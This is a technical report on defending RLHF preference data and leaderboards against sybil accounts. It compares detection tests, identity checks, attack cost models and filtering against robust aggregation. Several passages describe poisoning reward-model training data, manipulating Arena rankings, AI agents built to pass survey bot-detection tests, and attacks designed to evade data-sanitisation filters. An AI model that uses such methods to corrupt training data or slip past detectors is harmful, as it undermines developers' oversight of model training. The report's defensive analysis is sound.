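An operator can escape detection by spreading votes over many accounts. If each account casts only 20 votes, its score rises by about 1.7 on average, and most accounts never reach 4. Two hundred such accounts could still cast 4,000 votes.

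The developer can respond by pooling accounts that signed up at about the same time. Ten of these sybil accounts have 200 votes between them, so if they are the only members of a sign-up cohort, the pooled score usually reaches 4 by the third account. But if honest newcomers cast half of the cohort's votes, its agreement rate is 60% and the average step is almost zero. A test for a fall to 65% could detect a cohort in which sybils cast a quarter of the votes, but it would need more than 500 votes.

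Pooling also puts honest annotators at risk of removal. A vendor might recruit a team in a new country whose tastes differ from those of earlier annotators, and the test would flag the whole team. Even when a cohort contains sybils, deleting it also removes the honest people who joined that week. The developer can use a cohort alarm to decide which accounts to examine, but it is poor grounds for removing any of them.

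### Repeating the same comparisons

The developer can also repeat the same comparisons, with the same model responses, in every phase. These control items don't need a known correct choice, because the developer only checks whether people's choices change. Since the responses stay the same, any change can't be due to a new model.

Suppose 60% of annotators choose answer A in one phase. Sybils join in the next phase, cast one sixth of the votes and always choose B, which reduces A's share to 50%. With 100 votes per phase, the standard error of the difference is seven percentage points, so a ten-point drop could easily be chance. With 400 votes per phase, it is 3.5 points, so the same drop is unlikely to be chance.

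Smaller attacks take many more control votes to detect. If sybils cast 5% of the votes, A's share falls only to 57%, and the developer needs over 2,000 control votes per phase for the drop to reach two standard errors. A developer who knew which kind of answer the sybils favoured could spread those votes over several items. The votes would still cost as much as votes on new answers and would add very little to the reward model's training. Operators may also learn to recognise these items, as they can with gold questions.

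Looking at returning and new annotators separately makes the result easier to interpret. If returning annotators have changed their choices too, new instructions are a likely cause. If only the new accounts differ, they could be sybils or honest recruits with different tastes.

### Honest causes of the same patterns

Each of these patterns has innocent explanations, and a developer can check some of them against records of how the work was organised.

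| Pattern | Honest causes | What to check |
|---|---|---|
| Burst of accounts or votes | A vendor starts a new team; publicity or a holiday brings visitors | Hiring dates; whether the winning answers change too |
| Accounts active together | Shared shifts, time zones or batches of work | Work schedules; other accounts on the same shift |
| One account's votes change | New guidelines, a changed model, or learning | Whether other annotators change in the same phase |
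| Choices on control items change | New guidelines or a different workforce | Returning and new annotators separately |

Changing the model can cause many false alarms at once. As training improves the weaker answers, the two answers in a pair may become harder to tell apart. Under the Bradley-Terry model, 70% agreement corresponds to a score gap of 0.85. If the typical gap halves, agreement falls to about 60% even if annotators are just as honest, and the cumulative-sum test would then raise a false alarm about once every 100 votes. Comparing each account with others in the same phase, instead of with its own past, avoids this problem as long as sybils make up only a small part of the phase.

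An annotator's learning is harder to separate from manipulation, because people learn at different speeds. An annotator who starts checking facts may disagree more often with a reward model that favours confidently stated errors. The test would then flag someone whose work had improved.

### When accounts are cheap to replace

Detecting an account achieves little if its operator can open another the next day. Friedman and Resnick (2001), in *The social cost of cheap pseudonyms*, study this problem in online communities where people can misbehave and return under a new name. Cooperation can survive if newcomers accept worse treatment until they have built a reputation. That treatment is unfair to honest newcomers, but Friedman and Resnick prove that no stable arrangement achieves much more cooperation in their model, where members of a large population meet at random and occasionally make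 mistakes.

For preference data, dues could mean ignoring each account's first 50 votes while still testing them. An operator who abandons every account after 40 dishonest votes would have to cast 90 votes from each one to get 40 counted. On a paid platform, however, the operator would also earn wages for the 50 uncounted votes, and the developer would pay for votes it doesn't use.

The share of honest votes lost depends on how many votes each annotator casts. Ignoring 50 votes per person would discard about 2% of the data from a workforce like HH-RLHF's. The same rule would discard nearly all of Arena's data, because its visitors have averaged about three votes each.

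## What do identity checks prove, and what do they cost?

Ignoring newcomers' first votes burdens honest visitors as well as sybil operators. An identity check puts more of the burden on operators, because an honest annotator goes through it once and an operator has to get every account through it. How much this helps depends on what the check proves and how much it costs to get another account past it. Most of the evidence comes from paid online surveys, which recruit from some of the same platforms as annotation projects, and from cost estimates for Arena.

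### Four claims about an account

A check may support any of four claims:

- A human runs the account. This rules out full automation, but one person can still run ten accounts by hand.
- A distinct human runs it, so no other account belongs to the same person. This claim matters most against sybils.
- An accountable human runs it, whom the collector can find, ban or refuse to pay.
- The same human runs it as last time, so the account has not changed hands.

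An identity check can show that a person has not enrolled before without showing that the same person is still using the account. World ID, a system that enrols people by scanning their irises, checks these separately. *BioBind* (2026) describes an iris comparison, which establishes that a newcomer has not enrolled before, and a later face check on the user's phone, which re-authenticates the person. If someone enrolled honestly and then gave the account away, only the face check could reveal the change.

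None of the four claims shows that the votes are sincere. An employee who passes every check can still vote for their company's product on every pair. But a check can limit how many accounts that employee has. By Douceur's arithmetic, cutting accounts per person from ten to two lets the same voting rule withstand five times as many dishonest people.

### Seven checks compared

*Personhood credentials* (Adler, Hitzig and colleagues, 2024) argues that existing checks often fail against capable AI, exclude some people or reveal too much about them. The table applies these criteria to checks on annotators, partly by inference from how each check works.

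| Check | Claim it supports | Known weakness | Burden |
|---|---|---|---|
| CAPTCHA (a puzzle meant to stop bots) | Human, at that moment | Advanced bots can solve many | Little personal data; hard for some disabled people |
| Email or phone number | Same holder as last time, weakly | One person can have several | Phone numbers can identify people |
| Payment details | Accountable human | One person can have several payment accounts | Reveals a legal name; excludes people without a bank account |
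| Identity document and live face check | Distinct and accountable human, if the collector compares accounts | AI makes convincing fakes easier | Reveals full identity; excludes people without papers |
| Biometric uniqueness | Distinct human | Users depend on the enrolling operator | Sensitive body data; access to a scanner |
| Personhood credential | Distinct human, per issuer | Holders may lend it; little practical use so far | Little data by design; requires an issuer that accepts the person |
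| Repeated timed challenges | Human, each time | AI progress; one person can serve several accounts | Interruptions; hard for some disabled people |

A document check supports more claims about an annotator than a CAPTCHA does, but it burdens honest people less evenly. Suppose a fifth of the annotators live in a region where 30% lack the required papers, compared with 5% elsewhere. The check reduces the region's share of the workforce from 20% to 15.6%, even if none of its annotators were fake. If opinions differ by region, the reward model shifts too.

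Identity checks can also change how the people who remain vote. Huang and colleagues warn in *Exploring and Mitigating Adversarial Manipulation of Voting-Based Leaderboards* that visitors may use Arena differently once they are no longer anonymous. Someone who has just shown a passport might avoid medical or political prompts, or vote for the answer that looks more respectable.

### Proving uniqueness without giving a name

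Personhood credentials are meant to show that someone is a distinct human without revealing who they are. Adler and colleagues require that an issuer give each eligible person at most one credential, and that nobody be able to link the holder's activity across services, even if the services and the issuer share their records.

A government or other trusted body might examine a physical document or meet the applicant in person, then issue a credential that the person keeps on a phone. When the person joins a service, the phone sends a zero-knowledge proof, which shows that it holds a valid credential and reveals nothing else. The service sees a pseudonym that stays the same on every visit but differs from the person's pseudonyms on other services. A second sign-up with the same credential would produce the same pseudonym, so the service could refuse duplicate accounts and stop banned users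 from returning with that credential.

The design relies on AI systems being unable to appear in person or break modern cryptography, so it does not weaken as language models improve at conversation or puzzles.

Two features that protect users would limit the credential's value for preference data. First, a person's pseudonyms at different services can't be linked. If a developer buys votes from three vendors and each counts as a separate service, the developer can't tell when one annotator has supplied votes through all three. Second, the limit of one credential per person applies separately for each issuer. Adler and colleagues favour having several issuers, so that no single body decides who counts as a person, but a platform that accepts credentials from four issuers may let someone open four accounts.

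Personhood credentials are still largely a proposal. Adler and colleagues point to British Columbia's Person Credential as a related system, while *Clear Human Web* (2026) describes personhood credentials as a framework that has not been deployed. It contrasts them with iris-based systems, which exist but rely on one private operator to enrol people. Its proposal builds on the European Union's digital identity wallet, since EU rules already require each member state to give people a unique set of identification data. That would avoid a new biometric database but make access depend on a government's records.

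### Challenges that repeat

A credential shows that somebody enrolled, perhaps years ago. Maleki, Sainz and Legarda (2026), in *Human Challenge Oracle*, propose checking again and again. In each time window, an account must solve a short new challenge before a deadline or become inactive. Each solution works only for that account and window, so an operator can't store solutions or share them between accounts. This gives a simple limit:

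$$\text{active accounts} \;\le\; \text{people available} \times \text{challenges each can solve per window}$$

The limit still applies if an operator pays people to solve the challenges, because each extra account takes more of their time in every window.

Maleki and colleagues tested four kinds of challenge on 30 people, who each attempted 20 of every kind, and on publicly available AI models.

| Challenge | Human success | Average human time | AI success |
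|---|---|---|---|
| Matching distorted images | 92% | 6.2 seconds | 12% |
| Quick reasoning | 85% | 11.8 seconds | 18% |
| Speaking or moving on request | 100% | 8.1 seconds | About 0% |
| Following moving objects | 95% | 14.5 seconds | About 0% |

Models will probably do better on these tests as they get faster, even if their abilities don't otherwise improve. They took about 18 seconds on the images and 22 on the reasoning tasks, and Maleki and colleagues attribute a significant fraction of failures to slowness alone. Allowing retries would also narrow the gap between models and people. If an account needs one success in three independent attempts at the reasoning task, 99.7% of people and 45% of automated accounts would pass.

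The effort of passing challenges can be very low even if it grows in proportion to the number of accounts. At ten seconds per challenge, one person can solve 360 in an hour, enough to keep 360 accounts active if each needs one success a day. If a site instead challenged every account at the same moment with a 30-second deadline, one person could pass for only about three accounts, but honest annotators who were asleep or at lunch would also fail.

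The checks would take paid annotators little time. For an average HH-RLHF annotator, a ten-second challenge before every 20 conversations would have taken about 20 minutes in total. Maleki and colleagues acknowledge that frequent challenges tire people and that some tasks are unsuitable for people with impaired sight, hearing or movement. A platform would need to offer these people alternatives that are just as hard to automate.

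### What an attack costs

No check makes extra accounts impossible, so Huang and colleagues compare defences by how much they add to the price of an attack. Their model is

$$\text{cost} = \left\lceil \frac{N}{m} \right\rceil c_{\text{account}} + N\,c_{\text{action}} + c_{\text{detector}}$$

Here N is the number of actions (votes or prompts), m is the most that one account may take, and the brackets mean rounding up. The other terms are the price of an account, the cost of each action and the one-time cost of a tool that recognises which model wrote an answer. Huang and colleagues put the tool's cost at $440. Arena had defences at the time. Without them, one account would be enough and each action would cost almost nothing, so the tool would be nearly the whole cost of manipulating Arena's ranking. Someone corrupting preference data might not need the tool, because they may care about what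 an answer contains rather than which model wrote it.

An attacker who wants 1,000 votes from accounts limited to 20 votes each needs 50 accounts. Excluding the cost of the tool and of each action, the attack costs $5 at $0.10 per account, or $2,500 if an identity check raises the price to $50 per account.

A rate limit forces the attacker to buy more accounts, so it adds more to the total cost when accounts are expensive. With five votes per account instead of 20, the attacker needs 200 accounts, and the cost rises to $10,000. With accounts at $0.10, the same limit would raise the cost only from $5 to $20, so a rate limit does little without some check on who can open an account.

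Huang and colleagues suggest basing the limit on honest use, for instance the number of queries a median user makes. This suits a site like Arena, where most visitors vote only a few times, but a project with a small workforce would lose most of its data. A limit of 20 conversations per annotator would have cut HH-RLHF by more than 99%. Daily limits restrict honest workers less but give a patient attacker more votes per account. At 20 votes a day for ten days, five accounts can cast the 1,000 votes, and at $50 per account the attacker spends $250.

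A defender can also make each action more expensive. A CAPTCHA on every vote adds a small cost. Arena could also reject repeated prompts, which would force the attacker to prepare a new recognition tool for each prompt, at an estimated $2.20 each. In the simulation that moved a model from fifth place to first, the attacker submitted 206,000 prompts, so this rule could add about $450,000. The rule would have little effect if the attacker could recognise the model's answers without a tool, for example by a hidden watermark.

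On paid platforms, wages offset the attacker's costs. If a vote pays more than it costs to cast, the attacker profits on each vote and can eventually recover the price of the account.

### Why accomplices limit the gain

An operator can rent an account from someone who passed the check honestly, or pay that person to vote as instructed. If such people charge r, the attacker never has to pay more than

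$$\min(c_{\text{account}},\, r)$$

for each account. Suppose they charge $30. The 1,000-vote attack then costs $1,500, whether getting a false account past the check would cost $50 or $5,000. Beyond $30, a stricter check adds to the burden on honest annotators and nothing to the cost of the attack.

Rented accounts and paid accomplices defeat different checks. A rented account has a new user, so a face check at each session could catch the change or force the owner to be present, which would probably raise the rent. A paid accomplice is human, distinct from other annotators, accountable, and the same person as last time, so all four identity claims are true even though the votes are false. Huang and colleagues accept that this would make stopping a well-resourced attacker almost unfeasible.

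People trade accounts. The Association for Psychological Science's *The Biggest Threat to Online Data Collection Is Humans, Not Bots* reports that the researcher Litman found Facebook posts offering Mechanical Turk worker numbers for sale. He also found that many apparent bots were people abroad with little English who were answering surveys for money, and who would therefore pass a test that checks only whether a worker is human.

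A high account price still has some value when accomplices can be hired cheaply. Recruiting 50 people takes longer than opening 50 accounts, and any of those recruits may reveal the scheme.

### Automated respondents in paid studies

Online surveys offer the best evidence on whether automated accounts get into paid work. In *The Potential Existential Threat of Large Language Models to Online Survey Research*, Westwood (2025) argued that researchers can no longer assume a coherent response came from a human. He built an AI agent that took surveys and got past attention checks, logic puzzles and questions meant to expose machines. Its success rate was 99.8%, according to the abstract as reproduced in Kiwiblog's *AI and online panels* (2025). The study did not show that anyone else was using such an agent.

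Zhang, Walatka and colleagues (2026) estimated how common AI agents are in online surveys in *Estimating the threat of AI-agent responding across online survey platforms*. They first tried 12 detection tests on 211 people in person, and kept five that people rarely failed but AI agents often did. The signs they tested for included unnatural typing, obedience to instructions that only a machine could read, and suspiciously wide knowledge. They then ran the survey on seven platforms.

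| Source | Respondents | Failed at least one test |
|---|---|---|
| In person | 211 | 2.4% |
| Prolific | 200 | 6.0% |
| Verasight | 105 | 8.6% |
| CloudResearch Connect | 205 | 10.8% |
| Cint Theorem | 76 | 11.8% |
| Clickworker | 105 | 14.3% |
| Qualtrics | 102 | 19.6% |
| Mechanical Turk, through CloudResearch | 100 | 41.0% |

Prolific's rate did not differ significantly from the in-person rate. Some failures elsewhere may also come from people who looked up answers or pasted text. Mechanical Turk, the clear outlier, stopped accepting new customers at the end of July 2026.

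Other evidence shows the same pattern with lower numbers. Retraction Watch's *Are AI chatbots infiltrating online survey data?* describes a preprint in which fewer than 1% of about 4,800 responses from 12 companies looked automated, compared with about 16% of 400 from Mechanical Turk. The participants had high approval ratings, which may explain part of the gap. Prolific funded the study and built the detector. The detector made no mistakes on 125 automated and 124 human surveys, but a test that small can't rule out a false positive rate of 2% or 3%, so the few flags outside Mechanical Turk could all be errors. Westwood objected that outsiders can't verify the detector and that Prolific has a financial stake in the result. Rothschild, Barari and colleagues (2026), two of whom have worked for or advised Prolific, argue that Westwood and others overstate the threat and confuse separate risks.

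Identity checks may explain some of the differences between platforms. In March 2026, Prolific's website promised researchers "100% human, ID-checked participants", as quoted in *Recognising and mitigating LLM Pollution in online behavioural research*. Zhang and colleagues independently confirmed that the platforms with low failure rates have enrolment procedures that seem to prevent anyone from launching many agents at once. The comparison can't isolate the effect of enrolment, because the platforms also differ in pay and participants. Most research platforms require only minimal proof that a participant is human, according to *How online studies must increase their defences against AI*.

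An identity check also can't show that the answers are the participant's own. In a pilot study on Prolific, reported in the paper on LLM pollution, 45% of participants copied or pasted something on a page with an open-ended question. Some may have had innocent reasons, but an ID check can't show which ones did.

Zhang and colleagues' most effective test examined typing, so it wouldn't work on an annotator who only clicks on the better of two answers. They also asked an expert who knew the tests to build an agent that could pass them. The final version always passed the four tests it tried to evade, but it cost $6.23 per survey, while participants earned $1. Zhang and colleagues conclude that nobody would use such an agent to make money. Someone who wanted to change the results could still accept the loss of $5.23 per survey, or $5,230 for a thousand, though they would need enough accounts.

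### Proof that nobody verifies

Some systems let users supply their own evidence that they are genuine. ERC-8004, a public registry on several blockchains, gives software agents an identity and lets people leave feedback about them. Reviewers can attach proof that they paid the agent, but the registry neither requires nor checks it. Xiong, Li and colleagues collected all the feedback on three blockchains up to May 13, 2026, for *Can Trustless Agents Be Trusted?* (2026). The median cost of leaving a record was between a quarter of a cent and 5.5 cents.

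Xiong and colleagues flagged reviewers as sybils when their accounts traced back to the same first source of funds. Declared proof of an interaction was not a sign that a reviewer was honest. On the Base blockchain, flagged reviewers wrote 92.6% of the 770 records that declared a payment and 92.6% of the 121,970 records with no evidence of any interaction. On Ethereum, they wrote all 40 records that declared a payment or a completed task, compared with 40.6% of the rest.

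The flags are uncertain because unrelated people can get their first funds from the same place. The setting is far from RLHF, but a developer faces a similar problem when annotators tick a box to say they have only one account, or when a vendor says it has verified its workforce but offers no records.

Xiong and colleagues recommend checking that each declared payment went to the agent under review before the feedback appeared. This would stop reviewers from inventing payments, but it might not stop sybils. On Base, 668 of the 770 declared payments matched real transfers into a shared escrow account, which holds money until a job is finished. Even if those 668 include every unflagged record, more than 600 of them came from flagged reviewers. An operator willing to make small real payments could pass the stricter check.

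## Does removing fake annotators first beat robust aggregation?

Removing fake annotators first, for example with an identity check, beats robust aggregation when sybils make up at least half of the accounts and the filter rarely makes mistakes. When sybils are a small minority, a robust rule does about as well, and a filter that removes honest annotators can do more harm than the sybils would. The evidence is one direct comparison in federated learning, some tests in crowdsourcing and ranking, and arithmetic. Researchers do not appear to have compared the two defences on a reward model trained with votes from known sybil accounts.

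### Ten hospitals and up to fifteen sybils

Tertulino, Almeida and Alencar ran the closest comparison in *Trustworthy Blockchain-based Federated Learning for Electronic Health Records*. They divided 546,028 hospital admissions among ten simulated hospitals, which jointly trained a small neural network to predict which patients would die in hospital. Between 2 and 15 sybils joined from the tenth of 50 training rounds, making up 17% to 60% of the participants.

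The sybils attacked in three ways. Identical sybils all sent the same random update. Varied sybils each added their own random noise to that update to look less alike. Label-flipping sybils trained on real patient records with the outcomes reversed.

The researchers tested the median and several other rules. Krum adopts the single update that lies closest to its neighbours. FoolsGold penalises similar updates. The identity gate averages only the updates from hospitals that hold a credential from a trusted authority.

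The table gives each model's AUC, which is the chance that it assigns a higher risk to a random patient who died than to a random survivor. Random guessing gives an AUC of 0.5. "Held" means that the AUC under attack stayed close to the AUC without an attack.

| Attack | Sybils | Median | Krum | FoolsGold | Gate, then average |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Identical | 5 (33%) | 0.892 | Held | 0.888 | 0.873 |
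| Identical | 10 (50%) | 0.500 | Below 0.5 | 0.888 | 0.873 |
| Varied | 5 | Held | Held | 0.464 | 0.873 |
| Varied | 10 | 0.792 | 0.897 | Failed | 0.873 |
| Label-flipping | 5 | 0.883 | 0.889 | 0.893 | 0.872 |
| Label-flipping | 10 | 0.186 | 0.113 | 0.892 | 0.873 |

With five sybils, removing them first was no better than using the median. The gate scored about 0.02 lower, which is less than the variation between runs. Tertulino and colleagues attribute the gap to plain averaging, which drifted over many rounds, rather than to the gate. With no defence, five identical sybils cut the score to 0.568.

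With ten sybils, the gate had a clear advantage. Under label-flipping, the median and Krum both produced models that ranked most survivors as more at risk than the patients who died. Krum withstood ten varied sybils because their noise scattered them, leaving the honest hospitals as the tightest group. With less noise, Krum still worked, but the median's score dropped to 0.500. An attacker who knows which rule is in use can therefore choose the amount of noise that defeats it.

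FoolsGold, which reduces the weight of participants that resemble each other, did well against similar sybils, even when they were in the majority. It failed when the sybils varied. The honest hospitals had learned the same medical patterns, so they looked more alike than the sybils did. FoolsGold reduced the hospitals' weight until, by round 26, five sybils had all of it.

Werthenbach and Pouwelse (2023), in *Towards Sybil Resilience in Decentralized Learning*, reproduced FoolsGold's advantage over plain averaging on an image-recognition task. They also built a variant for networks without a central server, and found that attackers succeeded more often against it when they used fewer sybils. Extra accounts can therefore weaken an attack when the defence penalises similarity, unless the attacker makes the accounts behave differently.

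### Insiders, and what carries over to votes

The gate did not protect against hospitals that held a real credential and reversed their own labels. One such insider cut the average score to 0.746, and two cut it to 0.411. Applying the median to the hospitals the gate had admitted raised these scores to 0.894 and 0.893. The same combination scored 0.893 against 5, 10 or 15 identical sybils. Each insider test had only three runs, and the single insider did little damage in two of its three.

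The comparison favoured the robust rules in two ways. The researchers gave Krum the true number of sybils, or the nearest its formula allows, but a real developer wouldn't know the true number. The median doesn't need it. The attacks were also simple, and Tertulino and colleagues note that carefully optimised updates can defeat robust rules even when sybils are a minority.

The comparison favoured the gate even more because the gate rejected all 15,785 sybil submissions. This result follows from the assumption that the authority is honest and issues credentials only to real hospitals. Annotators have no equivalent of the public bodies that license hospitals. The experiment therefore shows what a perfect filter achieves, but not how a filter that makes mistakes would compare with the median.

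Hospital records also show whether each patient died or survived, so a developer can measure how much accuracy a defence preserves. Preferences offer no such test, and honest annotators disagree about them far more than honest hospitals disagree about medical facts. The random updates have no real counterpart in voting, because a vote can only be for one answer or the other. Label-flipping is the closest equivalent, and it was the attack that damaged the median and Krum most.

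The robust rules also depend on an honest majority when applied to preference data. The gate doesn't use what participants send, so its protection doesn't depend on how many sybils apply.

### Filtering workers before counting their labels

Crowdsourcing research is closer to preference data because workers choose between two labels. Jagabathula, Subramanian and Venkataraman (2017), in *Identifying Unreliable and Adversarial Workers in Crowdsourced Labeling Tasks*, removed suspect workers and then applied six standard rules for combining the remaining labels.

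One method finds suspect workers by penalizing disagreement. When workers disagree about a task, each side splits a penalty of 1 equally among its members. If nine workers disagree with one, each of the nine gets 1/9 and the dissenter gets 1. A worker's score is their average penalty. A stricter version gives each side's whole penalty to one member and spreads these penalties as evenly as possible across workers, which protects better against coordinated groups.

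Both versions need an honest majority. If 60 people choose A and 40 choose B, each A voter gets a penalty of 1/60 and each B voter gets 1/40. If 25 sybils then join and vote for B, B becomes the larger side, and each honest A voter gets a bigger penalty than any sybil.

The table compares the accuracy of three approaches on five sets of labels, most of them from Mechanical Turk. It uses the harder version of the filter.

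| Task | Majority vote | Majority vote after filtering | Best of the six rules without filtering |
|---|---|---|---|
| Does one sentence follow from another? | 91.9% | 92.5% | 93.0% |
| Order of events | 93.9% | 94.4% | 94.4% |
| Relevance of documents, smaller set | 74.3% | 80.5% | 82.8% |
| Relevance of documents, larger set | 64.2% | 67.8% | 67.0% |
| Mood of tweets | 69.6% | 73.3% | 72.7% |

A simple vote after filtering beat the best unfiltered rule on two tasks, lost on two and tied on one. Both sets of scores are optimistic. For the filter, the researchers tried removing between one and ten workers and reported the best result. For the unfiltered rules, the table shows the best one on each task. On the smaller set of documents, the best rule scored only 56.1% on the order of events, barely better than chance. Filtering out five workers raised its score to 94.4%, so removing a few odd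 workers can greatly improve a rule that does poorly on unfiltered votes.

This data contained no known sybils. Many of the workers the filter removed gave nearly everything the same label or labelled without regard to the truth. Others were accurate on only one kind of answer, and Jagabathula and colleagues suggest that some of them held a consistent but unusual view of what makes a tweet positive. In a simulation with about 30 attackers among 100 workers, the filter removed ten workers, and 73% to 94% of them were attackers or inaccurate honest workers.

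Most of the six rules weight workers by their estimated reliability, as Dawid and Skene's method does, so coordinated sybils can mislead them. Jagabathula and colleagues prove that existing rules can perform very poorly against sophisticated attackers. *The Importance of Being Earnest in Crowdsourcing Systems* (2014) reports simulations in which an advanced method of combining answers improved results under ordinary conditions but could do extremely badly against adversaries. In the same simulations, even quite inaccurate estimates of workers' reputations helped when the organiser used them to assign tasks. *Crowdsourcing with Arbitrary Adversaries* presents a rule designed to withstand attacks, which still estimates reliability correctly when almost half of the workers collude.

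Filtering has the same limit. Jagabathula and colleagues show that k skilled attackers can make themselves indistinguishable from k honest workers, even if honest workers never make mistakes. A filter that uses only the labels then can't identify the fake group more reliably than chance. The damage grows with the number of fake accounts and shrinks as more honest workers judge each task. This makes preference data vulnerable, because most comparisons may have only one judge.

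For their filter, Jagabathula and colleagues treat the majority's opinion as the right answer to subjective questions. But a developer who trains a reward model wants to know how many people preferred each answer, not only which one won, for example that 60 preferred A and 40 preferred B.

### Removing voters from a ranking

*Byzantine Spectral Ranking* (Datar, Rajkumar and Augustine, 2022) studies votes between pairs of items under the Bradley-Terry model, a setting close to how reward models learn. The attackers know the true scores, the honest votes and the algorithm, and can coordinate. Rank Centrality, a standard ranking method, fails when a fixed share of voters, however small, votes against the true order.

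Their algorithm removes some voters and then runs Rank Centrality on the rest. For each item, it works as follows:

1. A group of voters compares the item with a set of others.
2. The algorithm gives each of those comparisons a plus or a minus sign, and adds up each voter's votes with these signs.
3. It finds the median total and counts the voters who are far from it.
4. It repeats this for every possible pattern of signs, and removes the distant voters wherever there are too many of them.

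The repetition matters because a group of sybils might look normal on each comparison and still lean the same way across several. The algorithm uses a median to decide which annotators to remove, so it is both a filter and a robust method, like the filter algorithms from high-dimensional statistics.

Datar and colleagues prove that the method works while sybils are fewer than half the voters, and that no method can work reliably once they are half or more. If half the voters support one order and half support another, the votes look the same whichever half is honest.

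They also warn against trying to remove every suspicious voter. Their algorithm keeps voters who look hostile but have little effect on the ranking. A filter designed to catch every attacker might also remove these voters and lose their useful votes on other pairs.

In simulations with 200 items and 100 votes per pair, the new method did worst when all the sybils voted by the same arbitrary order, but its error was still about half that of Rank Centrality. When 30% of voters voted against the true order, Rank Centrality did hardly better than random, and the new method did better. In a test with 5,000 people's rankings of ten kinds of sushi, filtering usually reduced the error, but the order improved only a little because several kinds were almost equally popular.

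These results require far more votes than preference datasets provide. If sybils make up a sixth of the voters and each item is compared with 50 others, the guarantee requires about 2,000 votes on every pair. The researchers also had to loosen the algorithm's thresholds for the simulations, because at the theoretical settings it would have behaved exactly like Rank Centrality for any realistic number of items.

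### Attacks designed around the filter

Most tests of filters use attackers who ignore the filter. In *Stronger Data Poisoning Attacks Break Data Sanitization Defenses* (2018), Koh, Steinhardt and Liang designed attacks to evade it. They tried five kinds of filter, including ones that remove examples far from their neighbours and ones that remove examples the model fits badly. Adding 3% of bad data raised a spam detector's error from 3% to 24% and a film review classifier's error from 12% to 29%. The same filters defeated older attacks that weren't designed to evade them.

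The bad examples got through partly because they were close together, which made each one look normal. A coordinated group of accounts has the same advantage against a filter that compares annotators. The exact figures don't apply here, because those attackers could invent whole documents, while most annotators can only choose between two answers.

A developer can sometimes measure a filter's weakness to such attacks in advance. Steinhardt, Koh and Liang (2017), in *Certified Defenses for Data Poisoning Attacks*, calculate approximate upper limits on the damage when a developer removes outliers and then trains a model. A filter can therefore have an upper limit on the damage, as a robust rule does, but only if the developer analyses the filter and the training together.

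### What tests on preference data add

Bukharin and colleagues compared R3M with filtering on votes that nobody had corrupted, and this is still the closest test on language-model preferences. Other recent work improves one defence or the other without comparing them.

*Users as Annotators* (2025) proposes a filter for votes from a product's users. The method shows each user answers from a stronger and a weaker model. Attentive users should prefer the stronger model's answers more often, while careless users should choose each about equally. The method estimates how attentive each user is and trains only on the attentive users' votes. Because it targets carelessness, a sybil account could pass by choosing the stronger model's answer on most prompts. The filter might also exclude a sincere user who liked the weaker model's style.

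Ordinary training already withstands a fair amount of random error. *Aligning to Illusions* (2026) reports results for two reward models trained on HH-RLHF with randomly chosen votes reversed. The average score gap between preferred and rejected answers did not halve until about 16% of the votes were reversed for the smaller model, or 33% for the larger one. A filter that catches only careless annotators may therefore prevent little damage.

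Corrections for random error can also be useless against sybils. *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026) describes robust DPO, a form of direct preference optimisation that assumes people reverse each vote with a known probability ε. If L(A, B) is the ordinary loss when A is the recorded winner, robust DPO uses

$$\frac{(1-\varepsilon)\,L(A,B) - \varepsilon\,L(B,A)}{1-2\varepsilon}$$

On a single pair, this correction turns an observed share q for A into an estimated share of (q − ε)/(1 − 2ε). Suppose 20 sybils have turned a 60-to-40 lead for A into a tie. Then q is 0.5, and so is the estimate for every possible ε. The correction assumes that errors fall on both sides, so it cannot undo votes that all favour B.

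*Reliability-Weighted Direct Preference Optimization* (2026) blurs the line between filtering and robust aggregation. It gives each vote a reliability weight w between 0 and 1, and sets the probability of the recorded vote to

$$\frac{1}{2} + \left(w - \frac{1}{2}\right) m$$

Here m is the model's probability for the recorded choice minus its probability for the opposite one. For a vote that the model gave a 2% chance, m is −0.96. A weight of 1 leaves the probability at 2%, as in ordinary training. A weight of 0.5 makes it 50% whatever the model predicts, so the vote has no effect on training, as if a filter had removed it. A weight of 0 makes it 98%, so the vote counts as one for the other answer.

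Reversal is riskier than deletion when the dissenters are honest. In a 60-to-40 split, deleting ten honest votes for B raises A's share to 67%, and reversing them raises it to 70%. The method also depends on most votes being reliable, so it cannot correct for a sybil majority.

### When a filter does more harm than the sybils

The 60-to-40 example shows how a filter's mistakes compare with the damage it prevents. As before, every sybil chooses B. Suppose a detector catches 90% of the sybils but also removes ten honest people. If it flags accounts that vote like the sybils, all ten will be B voters. If its mistakes are unrelated to opinion, about six will be A voters and four will be B voters. The table shows A's share of the votes, which should be 60%.

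| Sybils | No filter | Filter removes ten honest B voters | Filter removes six A voters and four B voters |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 60% | 67% | 60% |
| 5 | 57% | 66% | 60% |
| 11 | 54% | 66% | 59% |
| 20 | 50% | 65% | 59% |

With 20 sybils, the one-sided filter cuts the error from ten points to five. With five sybils, it raises the error from three points to six. It starts to help at about 11 sybils, or 10% of all votes. As a rule of thumb, a filter like this helps once there are about as many sybils as honest dissenters it removes by mistake. A filter whose mistakes fall evenly on both sides helps as soon as there are any sybils, and its only drawback is a little lost data.

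The optimisation stage changes the size of these errors. In the first section's example, the model gave answer B about 2% of the time after training on only the honest votes, and half of the time with 20 sybils added. With the one-sided filter, it would give B 0.2% of the time. The filter's mistake does almost no harm if B is a dangerous answer, but if a religious or political minority prefers B, the filter has nearly removed that minority's preference from the model's output.

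On this one pair, a median works like a majority vote, so it can't improve the result. It becomes an alternative to removing accounts when each account has a score for some general quality, such as politeness. In the earlier bell-curve example, 20 sybils among 120 accounts could pull the median 0.25 standard deviations too low. If the detector removes 18 sybils and the ten lowest-scoring honest annotators, the average of the remaining 90 honest scores is 0.19 standard deviations too high. With five sybils, the median is only 0.06 too low, but removing the same ten honest annotators still makes the honest average 0.19 too high.

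These figures leave out the two sybils the detector missed, which keep their full weight in a plain average. If each reports a score 50 standard deviations below the honest average, the filtered result moves from 0.19 too high to 0.9 too low. A filter followed by a plain average is therefore safe only if the filter catches every sybil or the developer limits how extreme a score can be.

*Detecting adversaries in Crowdsourcing* (2021) suggests a gentler way to treat flagged accounts, which is to combine all their answers into one set and count it as a single extra annotator. In the 60-to-40 example with 20 sybils, the 28 flagged accounts would together cast one vote for B, and A's share would be 64.5% instead of 65.2%. That hardly helps the ten honest people among them. The method is more useful when the flagged accounts disagree with each other and their combined answer contains real information.

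### How far a filter alone can move the results

Filtering can change results substantially even when nobody is attacking. Ghafouri, Choi and colleagues (2026), in *Position: RLHF May Not Reflect Genuine Preferences*, looked for annotators who contradicted themselves in PluriHarms, a dataset in which 100 people rated the harmfulness of prompts from 0 to 100. Some prompts were paraphrases of others. When the same person rated two paraphrases, the scores differed by more than 30 points in 16.7% of pairs.

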